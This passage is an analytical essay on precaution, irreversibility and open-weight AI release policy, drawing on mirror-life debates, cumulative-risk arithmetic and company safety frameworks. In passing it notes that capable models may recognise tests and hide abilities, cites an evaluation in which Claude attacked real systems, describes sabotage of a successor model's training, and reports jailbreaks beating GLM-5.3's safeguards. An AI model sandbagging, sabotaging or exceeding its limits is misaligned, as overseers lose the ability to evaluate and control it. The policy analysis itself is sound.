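Neil Manson (2002), in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*, showed that a rule against anything that might cause a catastrophe defeats itself, because precautions might cause catastrophes too. Cutting carbon emissions could conceivably lead to economic collapse and then nuclear war, so the rule would forbid cutting emissions as well as continuing them. Similarly, withholding a model's weights could conceivably deprive a scientist of the tool that would have stopped the next epidemic.

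*The Precautionary Principle and the Dilemma Objection* (Steel 2013) answers this kind of objection by requiring precautions to be proportionate, which involves two tests. The consistency test requires that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution not also forbid it. The efficiency test favors the less costly of the precautions that pass the first.

A regulator that takes precautions only where there is evidence for every link in the chain could delay a model that had given testers substantial help with pathogens. The possibility that a scientist might have used the model to stop an epidemic would not rule out the delay, because nobody has evidence that this model would make the difference. If hospitals could show that they needed the model to detect outbreaks, a delay would fail the consistency test, and the regulator would have to find another precaution. Letting hospitals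 use a hosted version might pass, and it would be more efficient than a permanent ban if it dealt with the danger equally well.

This reply works, but a regulator that demands more evidence to avoid forbidding harmless actions will also miss more dangers that nobody has studied yet. A weaker standard, such as requiring a mechanism that independent experts consider plausible, would catch more of these dangers and still allow the statistics course.

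### Small risks that add up

A regulator who judges each step alone can also be too lenient. A 1 percent risk of catastrophe may seem tolerable if the benefits are large. But if a society takes 20 such steps and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each AI release. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one, and for every competitor's models. At 2 percent each, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

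These totals hold only if the risks are independent, which they often aren't. All three rows in the table describe 20 steps that each seem beforehand to carry a 1 percent risk.

| How the risks are related | Chance of catastrophe over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Independent | 18% |
| 10% chance that all the steps are of a dangerous kind, with a 10% risk each if they are | 9% |
| 1% chance that all are of a kind that is certain to cause catastrophe | 1% |

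In the middle case, people can learn from experience. If all 20 steps turn out harmless, the chance that they were of the dangerous kind falls from 10 percent to about 1.3 percent. A run of safe releases is therefore a good reason to relax, but only if the harm would have appeared by then. Someone may still have a copy of a released model that nobody has yet misused, and could misuse it later.

One remedy is to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the steps. To keep the combined risk of 20 independent steps at 1 percent, each can carry a risk of only about 1 in 2,000. A company doesn't control how many models its competitors release, so a regulator would have to manage the total.

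Regulators also need to compare each release with a fixed baseline. Suppose each new open-weight model makes attackers 10 percent more likely to succeed than they were with the best model already available. After ten releases, attackers are about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as they were at the start, but a regulator who compares each release only with the one before will see ten small increases.

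### Where biologists would draw the line on mirror bacteria

Biologists are debating where to stop on the way to creating mirror bacteria, which would be dangerous but don't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life overwhelmingly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned about such organisms in *Science*, as described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). They feared that immune systems would not stop mirror bacteria and predators would not eat them, so the bacteria could spread unchecked through people, crops and wild ecosystems. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe.

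Mirror bacteria were still hypothetical in November 2026, when *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimated that scientists might be able to make them in 10 to 30 years. Laboratories have already made some of the parts, including mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA.

Mirror life fits Gardiner's conditions unusually well. Nobody has reliable probabilities, and the worst case is a catastrophe for much of life on Earth. Creating it would also bring little benefit, because chemists can make many mirror molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs, without a living mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, tells BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that the debate is easier than for most technologies because the molecules are useful and not very dangerous, while the bacteria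 are dangerous and not very useful. Oehm has a commercial interest in keeping the molecules legal, but the United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* also rates the risk of mirror molecules as low and that of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

The biochemist David Perrin disputes the danger. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Scientists can investigate both points without building a mirror bacterium, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, is offering grants for such work. If Perrin is right, the world will have lost little by waiting to build one.

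AI developers can't easily separate the useful from the dangerous. The same weights may help a student understand viruses and help someone else misuse them. Developers can try filtering a model's training data, but this works only for some subjects and only for a while.

#### Five possible barriers

The warning in *Science* left open which earlier work should stop. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, point out that a ban on anything that could someday help would, at the extreme, cover all of biochemistry. They compare the research to a slippery slope and look for points where scientists would stop and reassess. Two of their five candidates involve the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins.

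| Possible barrier | Assessment by Evans and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Building an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Would stop useful research on ordinary biology |
| Building a mirror ribosome | Easy to tell when someone has crossed it; no viable mirror cell without one |
| Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or cell wall | Clear, but close to a living cell, and investors may already be committed |
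| Making a mirror cell that can reproduce | Clear, but few would do the work leading up to it if they had to stop there |
| Making a mirror cell that can live outside the laboratory | At the bottom of the slope |

Evans and colleagues suggest that the mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now, though they don't insist on any one barrier. They think a good barrier marks a difference that anyone can grasp. For about 50 years, scientists have distinguished between editing the genes of an existing person and making changes that the person's descendants would inherit. That line has held much better than a line between serious and less serious diseases probably would, because people can argue endlessly about what counts as serious.

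By this standard, publishing weights is a good place for a barrier, because a developer either has or hasn't uploaded the file. "Dangerous capability" has a less clear boundary, like "serious disease". A regulator that restricts only the release of dangerous models has to establish both release and danger, and should expect most of the arguments to be about whether a model is dangerous.

Oehm wants to draw the line well before the creation of a mirror bacterium, because if the line is just before the final bad outcome, even a small violation puts the world at risk. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, add that there are few reliable early warning signs, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

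In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* in Issues in Science and Technology, a RAND scientist replies to Evans and colleagues that planned pauses stop only researchers who follow the rules. The scientist argues that people who want to cause a catastrophe can't do all the foundational research themselves, so others should leave it undone. The scientist would give up some useful research to keep a wide gap between what is known and what a catastrophe would require. This argument is strong wherever legitimate researchers publish what they learn, as they often do in AI. If a laboratory publishes everything up to a dangerous step and then pauses, someone else has only that step left to take.

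Experts still disagree about whether making a mirror ribosome should be a red line. At a National Academies workshop in September 2025, one speaker suggested it as a red line because it might lead to a system that copies itself, while others thought large technical obstacles would remain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept one that was never put into a cell. At a 2026 panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Experts who fear mirror bacteria largely agree about the bacteria themselves, but they disagree more about red lines the further those lines are from that final step.

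### Three possible rules

#### Forbid the step

In July, the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. A ban is easy to understand and doesn't require officials to judge each project. It suits steps that have little benefit and are easy to recognise, such as creating mirror organisms or deliberately releasing a self-copying agent onto the internet.

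The American ban applies only to federally funded work. The policy encourages others to follow it and says that stopping all such research would need further legislation. It also allows purely computational work, including designing new organisms with software, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

A general ban on releasing weights would be far too broad, since most open-weight models have no credible path to catastrophe. Banning only dangerous models requires somebody to decide which ones are dangerous, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof.

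#### Shift the burden of proof

The same American policy puts the burden on researchers even when a dangerous result is only possible. They must assess the work's risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. An independent body then reviews the project before an agency funds it. If the work turns out to be of the forbidden kind, the researchers must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

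Häggström wants a similar rule for AI that would require developers to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. But he argues that current tests can't show this. No finite set of tests covers everything users will try, and a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. A developer that wants 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 2,000 attempts will defeat its safeguards needs about 6,000 independent attempts that all fail. Automated testing makes that possible, but the result doesn't cover methods the testers never thought of.

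So the effect of the rule depends on the standard of proof. Demanding proof of safety would amount to a ban, because no leading developer could then publish weights, while accepting any well-written report would make the rule a formality. Under a workable standard, regulators might ask for evidence about particular links, such as whether the model still gives no meaningful help with a weapon after an outside team has fine-tuned it for that purpose.

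Kaivanto recommends that regulators decide whether to stop an innovation by comparing the expected losses from stopping a safe one and allowing a harmful one. If neither loss is much larger than the other, regulators should allow a limited trial and watch the results. Kaivanto concedes that this works poorly for general-purpose AI models, because they have so many uses that nobody can credibly identify those losses. This is a reason to look for a rule that depends less on predicting losses.

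#### Require a tested way back

Collingridge, who did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma, advised preferring technologies that people can still correct when the choice turns out to be wrong. A rule based on this idea would require developers to show, before taking a step with a credible path to catastrophe, that they could reverse the step in time.

The developer would have to show that the method works, because a written plan can fail when people first try it. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June was in effect such a test, and it showed that the company couldn't cut off foreign users without cutting off everybody. A regulator could require a drill like this before a launch and set a time limit based on how quickly the harm could spread. Before an experiment with a self-copying agent, researchers would have to show that the network is isolated. They shouldn't take this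 on trust, given the evaluation in which Claude attacked real systems.

The rule has weaknesses. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done, and a developer with a reliable off switch may take more risks because of it. No developer can withdraw published weights, so the rule amounts to a ban on dangerous open-weight models, unless regulators allow an exception when the developer can prove that the path to catastrophe is closed. A discovery can't be taken back either, but delaying publication may be a substitute. Researchers could publish an attack on a cipher once its most important users had replaced the cipher and checked that the new systems worked.

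A combination of the three rules seems better than any one of them. Steps without a credible path to catastrophe should need no special permission, though regulators should track how their risks add up. Steps with such a path should normally require a tested way to reverse them, so that people can use a technology while they learn about it. If a step can't be reversed, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to take it. Bans are best reserved for steps like making mirror bacteria, where the benefit is small and the worst case is extreme.

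This combination works least well for arms races, because no government needs permission to enter one. Two governments could still work together on a way to reverse the race. For example, they could let inspectors practise on existing data centres and find out whether the inspections work before either country commits to much larger data centres.

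## What if others will take the step anyway, or waiting does lasting harm?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model can't stop a competitor from publishing one just as dangerous. If the competitor would do so within weeks, withholding the model seems to lose the developer money and deprive the public of a useful tool without making anyone safer. This is the replaceability objection, which also arises outside AI. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist, George, who hates chemical weapons but could get a job developing them. If George turns the job down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it, and the work will go faster.

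Waiting can also do harm that nobody can repair. If a model could help doctors find a treatment, patients who die while the developer is still testing the model gain nothing from its release. How much these two objections matter depends on how soon others would act and on what people would do with the extra time.

### How soon others would publish

Open-weight models usually match the leading hosted models within months. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on that scale was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of three months, so the gap doesn't seem to be closing on this measure. Both estimates are shorter than the six months to a year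 cited earlier.

The lag may be longer for some dangerous skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models on cyberattacks in mid-2026. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. It also got as far as a model released almost seven months before it in a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

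The narrowing may not have lasted. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match those jumps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Zhipu's later GLM-5.3 scored as well in October as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

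These studies compare open-weight models with closed ones. A developer deciding whether to publish weights also needs to know how soon someone else will publish equivalent weights, and that wait can be shorter than the lag between closed and open models. In Epoch AI's data, the best open-weight model of April 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. Zhipu had released GLM-5.1, with 149.9 points, 13 days earlier, and the margins of error overlap. If Moonshot had not released K2.6's weights, people would still have had a nearly equivalent open-weight model from Zhipu.

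But only a few companies publish weights this close to the frontier, so the lag would grow if two or three of them stopped. American companies might also lengthen it by making their hosted models harder to imitate.

A capability also spreads as it gets cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model that scored 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 66 percent a quarter, and half as fast two years later.

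Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated a slower decline in *The Price of Progress*, of five- to ten-fold a year. At those rates, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year, compared with about $77 at Roodman and Bye's rate. Benchmark prices are only a rough guide to the cost of real work, which includes failed attempts and checking. They also measure the cost of using a model, not of training one, so they don't show how soon a new developer could catch up.

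### What a release adds

Replaceability is closely related to a release's marginal risk. OpenAI measured that risk in August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues, describes how the company's researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the larger model. They fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biological threats and cyberattacks, then compared it with other models.

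Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. On some biological tests, gpt-oss did slightly better than existing open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI treated these results as support for publishing.

That conclusion was reasonable at the time. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and a Qwen model that Alibaba had published two weeks earlier scores about 146, so people could already download a model at least as capable. But OpenAI's team tested only two dangers and could not know how much better others would get at fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b.

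More recent open-weight models would be harder to clear this way. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the greatest cyber ability of any open-weight model when Zhipu released it, though it was well behind the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 came much closer to them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but researchers at Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 dangerous. They used it to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000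 each.

It is less clear how much harm GLM-5.3 has done. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but he expected existing risks to accelerate rather than suddenly change in kind. "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a website that uses it.

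The disclosures don't show what GLM-5.3 added, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and a flaw that someone reports and fixes is good news. Measuring GLM-5.3's effect would require data on successful attacks and on which models the attackers used.

Releasing a model can do harm even if someone else would have released an equivalent later, because it brings the danger forward. If misuse of the model does harm *h* each month, and the equivalent would have appeared *m* months later, the release adds roughly *m* × *h* of harm. Those months are probably also the worst, because defenders have had the least time to prepare.

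### How likely a rival has to be

The earlier release example can include a rival. Publishing the model immediately was worth 45, and waiting a year to learn whether it was dangerous was worth 85.5. Let *q* be the probability that somebody else publishes an equivalent model during that year. There is a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case the rival's release causes the loss of 1,000 that the developer was trying to prevent. This reduces the value of waiting by 0.05 × 1,000 × *q*:

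value of waiting = 85.5 − 50*q*

Waiting is better than publishing now if *q*, the chance that a rival will publish first, is below 0.81. The developer should therefore wait even if it puts that chance at 75 percent.

This formula rests on several assumptions:

- The rival's release does as much harm as the developer's own would have done.
- The developer's choice doesn't change what the rival does.
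- The developer learns the truth by the end of the year.
- Nobody publishes a dangerous equivalent after that.

The formula also ignores the small gain to the public if a rival publishes a safe model before the year is over.

Some of these assumptions favour waiting. With the imperfect tests described earlier, the limit on *q* falls from 81 to about 55 percent, or to about 70 percent if one also counts what the public gains when a rival publishes a safe model that the tests wrongly flagged. The last of these assumptions is probably the least realistic, since a careless rival could ignore the developer's findings and publish in the second year.

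For a model at the frontier, the measured lags suggest that *q* is close to 1. If defenders do nothing with the year, waiting is then worth only 35.5, compared with 45 for publishing now. If they do prepare, and *L* is the loss that a dangerous model would still cause, waiting is worth 85.5 − 0.05*L* even when a rival is certain to publish. This is more than 45 if *L* is below 810, so a year of preparation has to reduce the damage by only 19 percent to make waiting worthwhile.

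Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview was a bet of this kind. The company gave the model to selected defenders in April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 came out about five months later. Nobody has shown how much damage this prevented.

### Ten careful developers

If several developers can each take a step alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even when every developer is careful and wants the best for the world, because each may misjudge the consequences.

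Suppose ten developers have equivalent dangerous models, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one publishes.

The replaceability objection doesn't justify publishing here. One developer's restraint can't prevent the other nine from making a mistake, but together those nine have only a 37 percent chance of producing a release, and publishing would make it certain. With *q* at 0.37, waiting is worth 67, compared with 45 for publishing. It would take 33 competitors of this kind to push *q* past 81 percent.

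Bostrom and colleagues propose that developers share their evidence before any of them acts, or agree to follow a vote or an institution's decision. They also suggest that developers who can't communicate each consider why nobody else has acted.

The last remedy can make a large difference. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and its developer's tests wrongly clear 5 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.3 percent. If the developer then learns that a competitor's equally good, independent test flagged an equivalent model, the chance rises to about 3 percent. If three competitors all got that result, it rises to about 71 percent.

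In practice, a competitor's silence is weaker evidence than this. A company may keep its weights private because it earns more by hosting the model. Developers also use many of the same tests, so they may all miss the same danger. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would be 5 percent rather than 40, but sharing results would no longer help them find those mistakes.

The unilateralist's curse also concerns honest errors among people with similar aims. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 after Anthropic had publicly explained why it was restricting Mythos Preview. Zhipu may have known about the danger and thought the benefits were greater, in which case more evidence might not have changed its decision. Deferring to the group also has costs, because lone dissenters have sometimes been right. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that it is far from clear whether following their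 principle of deferring would have served people well in the past.

### What people gain from open weights

A group that always deferred to its most cautious members would lose many benefits. AISI, which warns about the risks of open-weight models, also lists their advantages, such as privacy, easy adaptation and a supply that no provider can change or cut off. The open-weight models it tested were also much cheaper than closed ones, which helps criminals as well as small charities. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

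Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Outside researchers could examine how well the *Deep Ignorance* safeguards lasted because the team had published its models for others to retrain. A company that keeps its weights private can give selected researchers similar access, but the company then decides who can evaluate its models.

Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points can be true, because an open-weight model helps defenders with skilled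 staff, such as Hugging Face, much more than it helps a hospital still running old software.

Elizabeth Seger, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). If a few companies control the only capable models, they can decide who uses them and on what terms, and a government can control everyone's access by pressuring those companies. The June shutdown of Fable 5 showed that this can happen quickly.

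Most of the other benefits don't require a developer to publish its most dangerous model immediately. A hospital that wants to keep patient records private can use an open-weight model that is a year old, and researchers can learn a lot from small models. Seger's argument is harder to answer this way, because an old model does little to offset the power of whoever has the newest. But open weights spread power unevenly, because the largest models need dozens of expensive chips. Publishing them mainly strengthens other companies and governments.

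### When waiting does lasting harm

Waiting can cause permanent losses. *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (Oliver Watson and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year, an average of nearly 40,000 a day. If regulators had spent another month checking that the vaccines were safe, hundreds of thousands more people might have died. Few AI models will matter that much, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

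Nuclear power is a slower example. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says that excessive regulation kept nuclear power from competing on cost, and that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution as a result. Governments could change the rules and build the reactors now, but that would not undo the deaths. The paper also warns that regulations tend to stay in place once adopted, so a precaution meant to be temporary can be hard to reverse.

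Waiting can also mean losing users permanently. If careful developers hold back while careless ones publish, businesses will build their products on the careless developers' models, and some will find it slow and expensive to switch. If a country waited several years, its developers might be able to win back few of those users. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants American companies to publish more open models, and the House report described earlier recommends something similar.

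In the release example so far, a safe model lost little value during a year of waiting and was still worth 90. The table shows what happens if it loses more.

| Value of a safe model after a year's wait | Waiting is better if the chance of an equivalent release is below |
|---|---|
| 90 | 81% |
| 70 | 43% |
| 50 | 5% |

If a safe model would be worth less than about 47 after a year, the developer should publish now even if it has no rivals. A developer that faces both a likely rival and a short-lived opportunity has much less reason to wait than one that faces either alone.

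When acting and waiting both close off options, advice to keep options open can't settle the choice. The economist Charles Kolstad described a similar conflict in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996). Carbon emissions are hard to take back, and a company can't recover the money it has spent on equipment to reduce them. Decision-makers have to compare how large and how likely each loss is.

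For a model release, the comparison is often easier than it looks, because the developer can host the model while it waits, so the public loses only the benefits of having the weights. Those losses will usually be modest if the delay lasts a few months. They grow if the delay has no end date, so anyone who imposes a delay has good reason to say when it will expire and what evidence would end it sooner.

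### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

Several writers would rather prepare society for dangerous capabilities than try to stop them from spreading. They differ mainly in how much time they expect there will be to prepare.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that controls would have to become increasingly intrusive as capabilities got cheaper to reproduce. She suggests making better use of the "adaptation buffer", the period between when a leading developer first achieves a capability and when it becomes widely available. People can then see what is coming and prepare.

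Toner's approach works only if the buffer is long enough to build the defences people need. By AISI's estimate, defenders have four to seven months to prepare for new cyber abilities. That is plenty of time to fix a browser, but not to replace the old equipment in every hospital or to develop and distribute a vaccine. Preparation against biological threats has to begin before any model poses them. The approach is an alternative to permanent restriction, but it still requires leading developers to delay publishing their best weights, because that delay creates the buffer. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, defenders would have had no head start.

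The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much more time. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform economies over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. The two distrust restrictions on who can have AI, because they think these are hard to enforce and would concentrate the technology in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so email filters are a better place to stop fraud than the model.

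Building resilience is sound advice for harms that are frequent and limited, such as fraud, because people can learn from each attack. Much of this work is worth doing whatever happens with AI. For example, checking orders for synthetic DNA would also hinder a terrorist who had never used a model. But slow adoption can hurt defenders more than attackers, because a criminal can start using GLM-5.3 the day after its release without getting purchasing approval or retraining thousands of staff. Resilience is also a poor substitute for prevention when a single event could kill millions of people, because society would have to survive the event before it could learn from it.

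Winter and Bullock plan for a period between these two. They think AI could bring changes as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that governments will need several years to build the ability to regulate it well. So they want governments to start building that ability now and put off most restrictions until the need is clear. They call this approach, which applies the idea of option value to governments, "radical optionality".

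Their proposals include requiring developers to report on their models, protecting employees who reveal dangers, testing models in government laboratories, improving the security of weights and hiring far more technical experts. They would also assure companies that sharing safety information with each other doesn't break competition law, which would help with the unilateralist's curse. They would let governments spend almost without limit on these measures, arguing that even a 5 percent chance of a measure being useful would justify the expense. They are much more careful about hindering innovation, which they expect their proposals to do very little.

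The June shutdown supports their argument for preparation. A government with better information and more experts might have asked for a narrower remedy.

But their plan relies on a warning that comes early enough. Winter and Bullock note that publicly releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal, though it might have done serious harm. Under reporting rules, officials could learn about such a release beforehand and still have no power to delay it. Winter and Bullock don't propose broader emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. A narrower power might be enough. Officials could be allowed to postpone a release of weights for a few months, based on written evidence that a court could review. This would restrict innovation more than Winter and Bullock want, and officials could still misuse it,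 but a wrongly delayed release could go ahead later.

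## How do present rules and company policies treat irreversible steps?

Most present rules don't mention irreversible steps, and the few that mention irreversibility usually refer to permanent harm. A rule can still prevent an irreversible step if it applies early enough, which depends on what triggers the rule.

| Trigger | Examples | Does it apply before the commitment point? | Who can enforce it? |
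|---|---|---|---|
| A capability | Company safety policies, European duties for the most powerful models | Yes, if the developer tests in time and the tests work | The company itself, or the European Commission |
| A release | Staged release, a ban on publishing dangerous weights | Yes | The developer, or a regulator with power to delay publication |
| A harm | Lawsuits, duties to report serious incidents | No, though the threat of a penalty may deter | Courts and regulators |
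| An attempt to replicate | Computer crime law, proposed international red lines | Usually not, because the agent is already running | Police and prosecutors at home, nobody internationally |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic count as irreversible

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To join that list, a risk must pass five tests. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must not have been possible with the tools of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that it is felt at once or cannot feasibly be repaired.

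That last test applies to the outcome, not to the step that led to it. A sudden harm meets the test even if people can fully recover from it, while a slow harm that people could in principle repair does not, even if it came from weights that nobody can recall. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, traces the test to Meta and identifies it as the only technical reason for leaving out persuasion. A campaign that gradually shifted a country's politics might never look instantaneous or beyond remedy, even though the election it influenced would be over by the time anyone proved it.

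OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model that reaches the "High" level before OpenAI deploys it. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its April 2025 safety framework and adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and announced stronger safeguards for its release. The announcement still linked to the 2025 framework, and it is unclear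 whether OpenAI has finished the new one. The revision may make the rules stricter, but OpenAI can change a threshold without outside approval, even just as a model reaches it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closer to addressing irreversible steps directly. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, has a threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, a model that helps train its successor might tamper with the training or with the evidence about the successor's safety. The threshold covers a lasting rise in the odds, so it can apply long before any catastrophe.

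Anthropic adds that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. People who notice that a model has corrupted its successor can usually delete the successor and train another. The suggested precautions are therefore mostly ways to detect sabotage, such as code review and monitoring, along with limits on what the model can access. The policy calls for developers to make a strong argument that such sabotage won't happen. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it.

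In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect model weights from theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a general method of bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. That may be right, but the reasoning doesn't consider whether each event can be reversed. Anthropic can block a bypass on its own servers, as it did in June 2026, but it can't get stolen weights back.

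### Lower thresholds for open weights

Unlike the previous two policies, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* was written mainly for models that anyone can download. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote it with Zhipu (now Z.ai). It is voluntary and covers only open-weight models near the frontier. Its central recommendation is that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a hosted one.

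Part of the reason is that a hosting company's controls reduce some of the risk. Publication also gives everyone access to the model at once, from ordinary users to groups with as much money and skill as the developer. Once a professional team has removed the safeguards and posted the result, an ordinary user needs no skill to run it. So the developer has to judge the model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves at release.

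The framework also considers society's defences against the harm. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than those defences can handle, so the same model might be unacceptable this year and acceptable once software makers have fixed the flaws it can find. This is sensible, but publicly posted weights are available in every country on the same day, and the framework does not specify whose defences count. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared places where the model could do serious damage.

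Developers then sort their models into three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others have modified the model | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Releases in stages, gives access to vetted users, or hosts the model while deciding |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

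Of the framework's zones, yellow differs most from its equivalent for hosted models. A company that hosts a yellow-zone model can check users' identities, filter their requests and keep offering the model indefinitely. These measures stop working once the weights are published, so a yellow-zone model's weights can't be released yet. Before the model can move to green, either the developer must have safeguards that last or society must become better defended. The fine-tuning experiments showed that few safeguards last, and according to the framework, the usual tests overstate their durability.

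The framework sets no numerical limits and relies on the developer's holistic judgment. It also leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse. This reasoning is hard to accept for self-copying agents, because no developer can switch them off if they run on downloaded weights.

### Staged release, from GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

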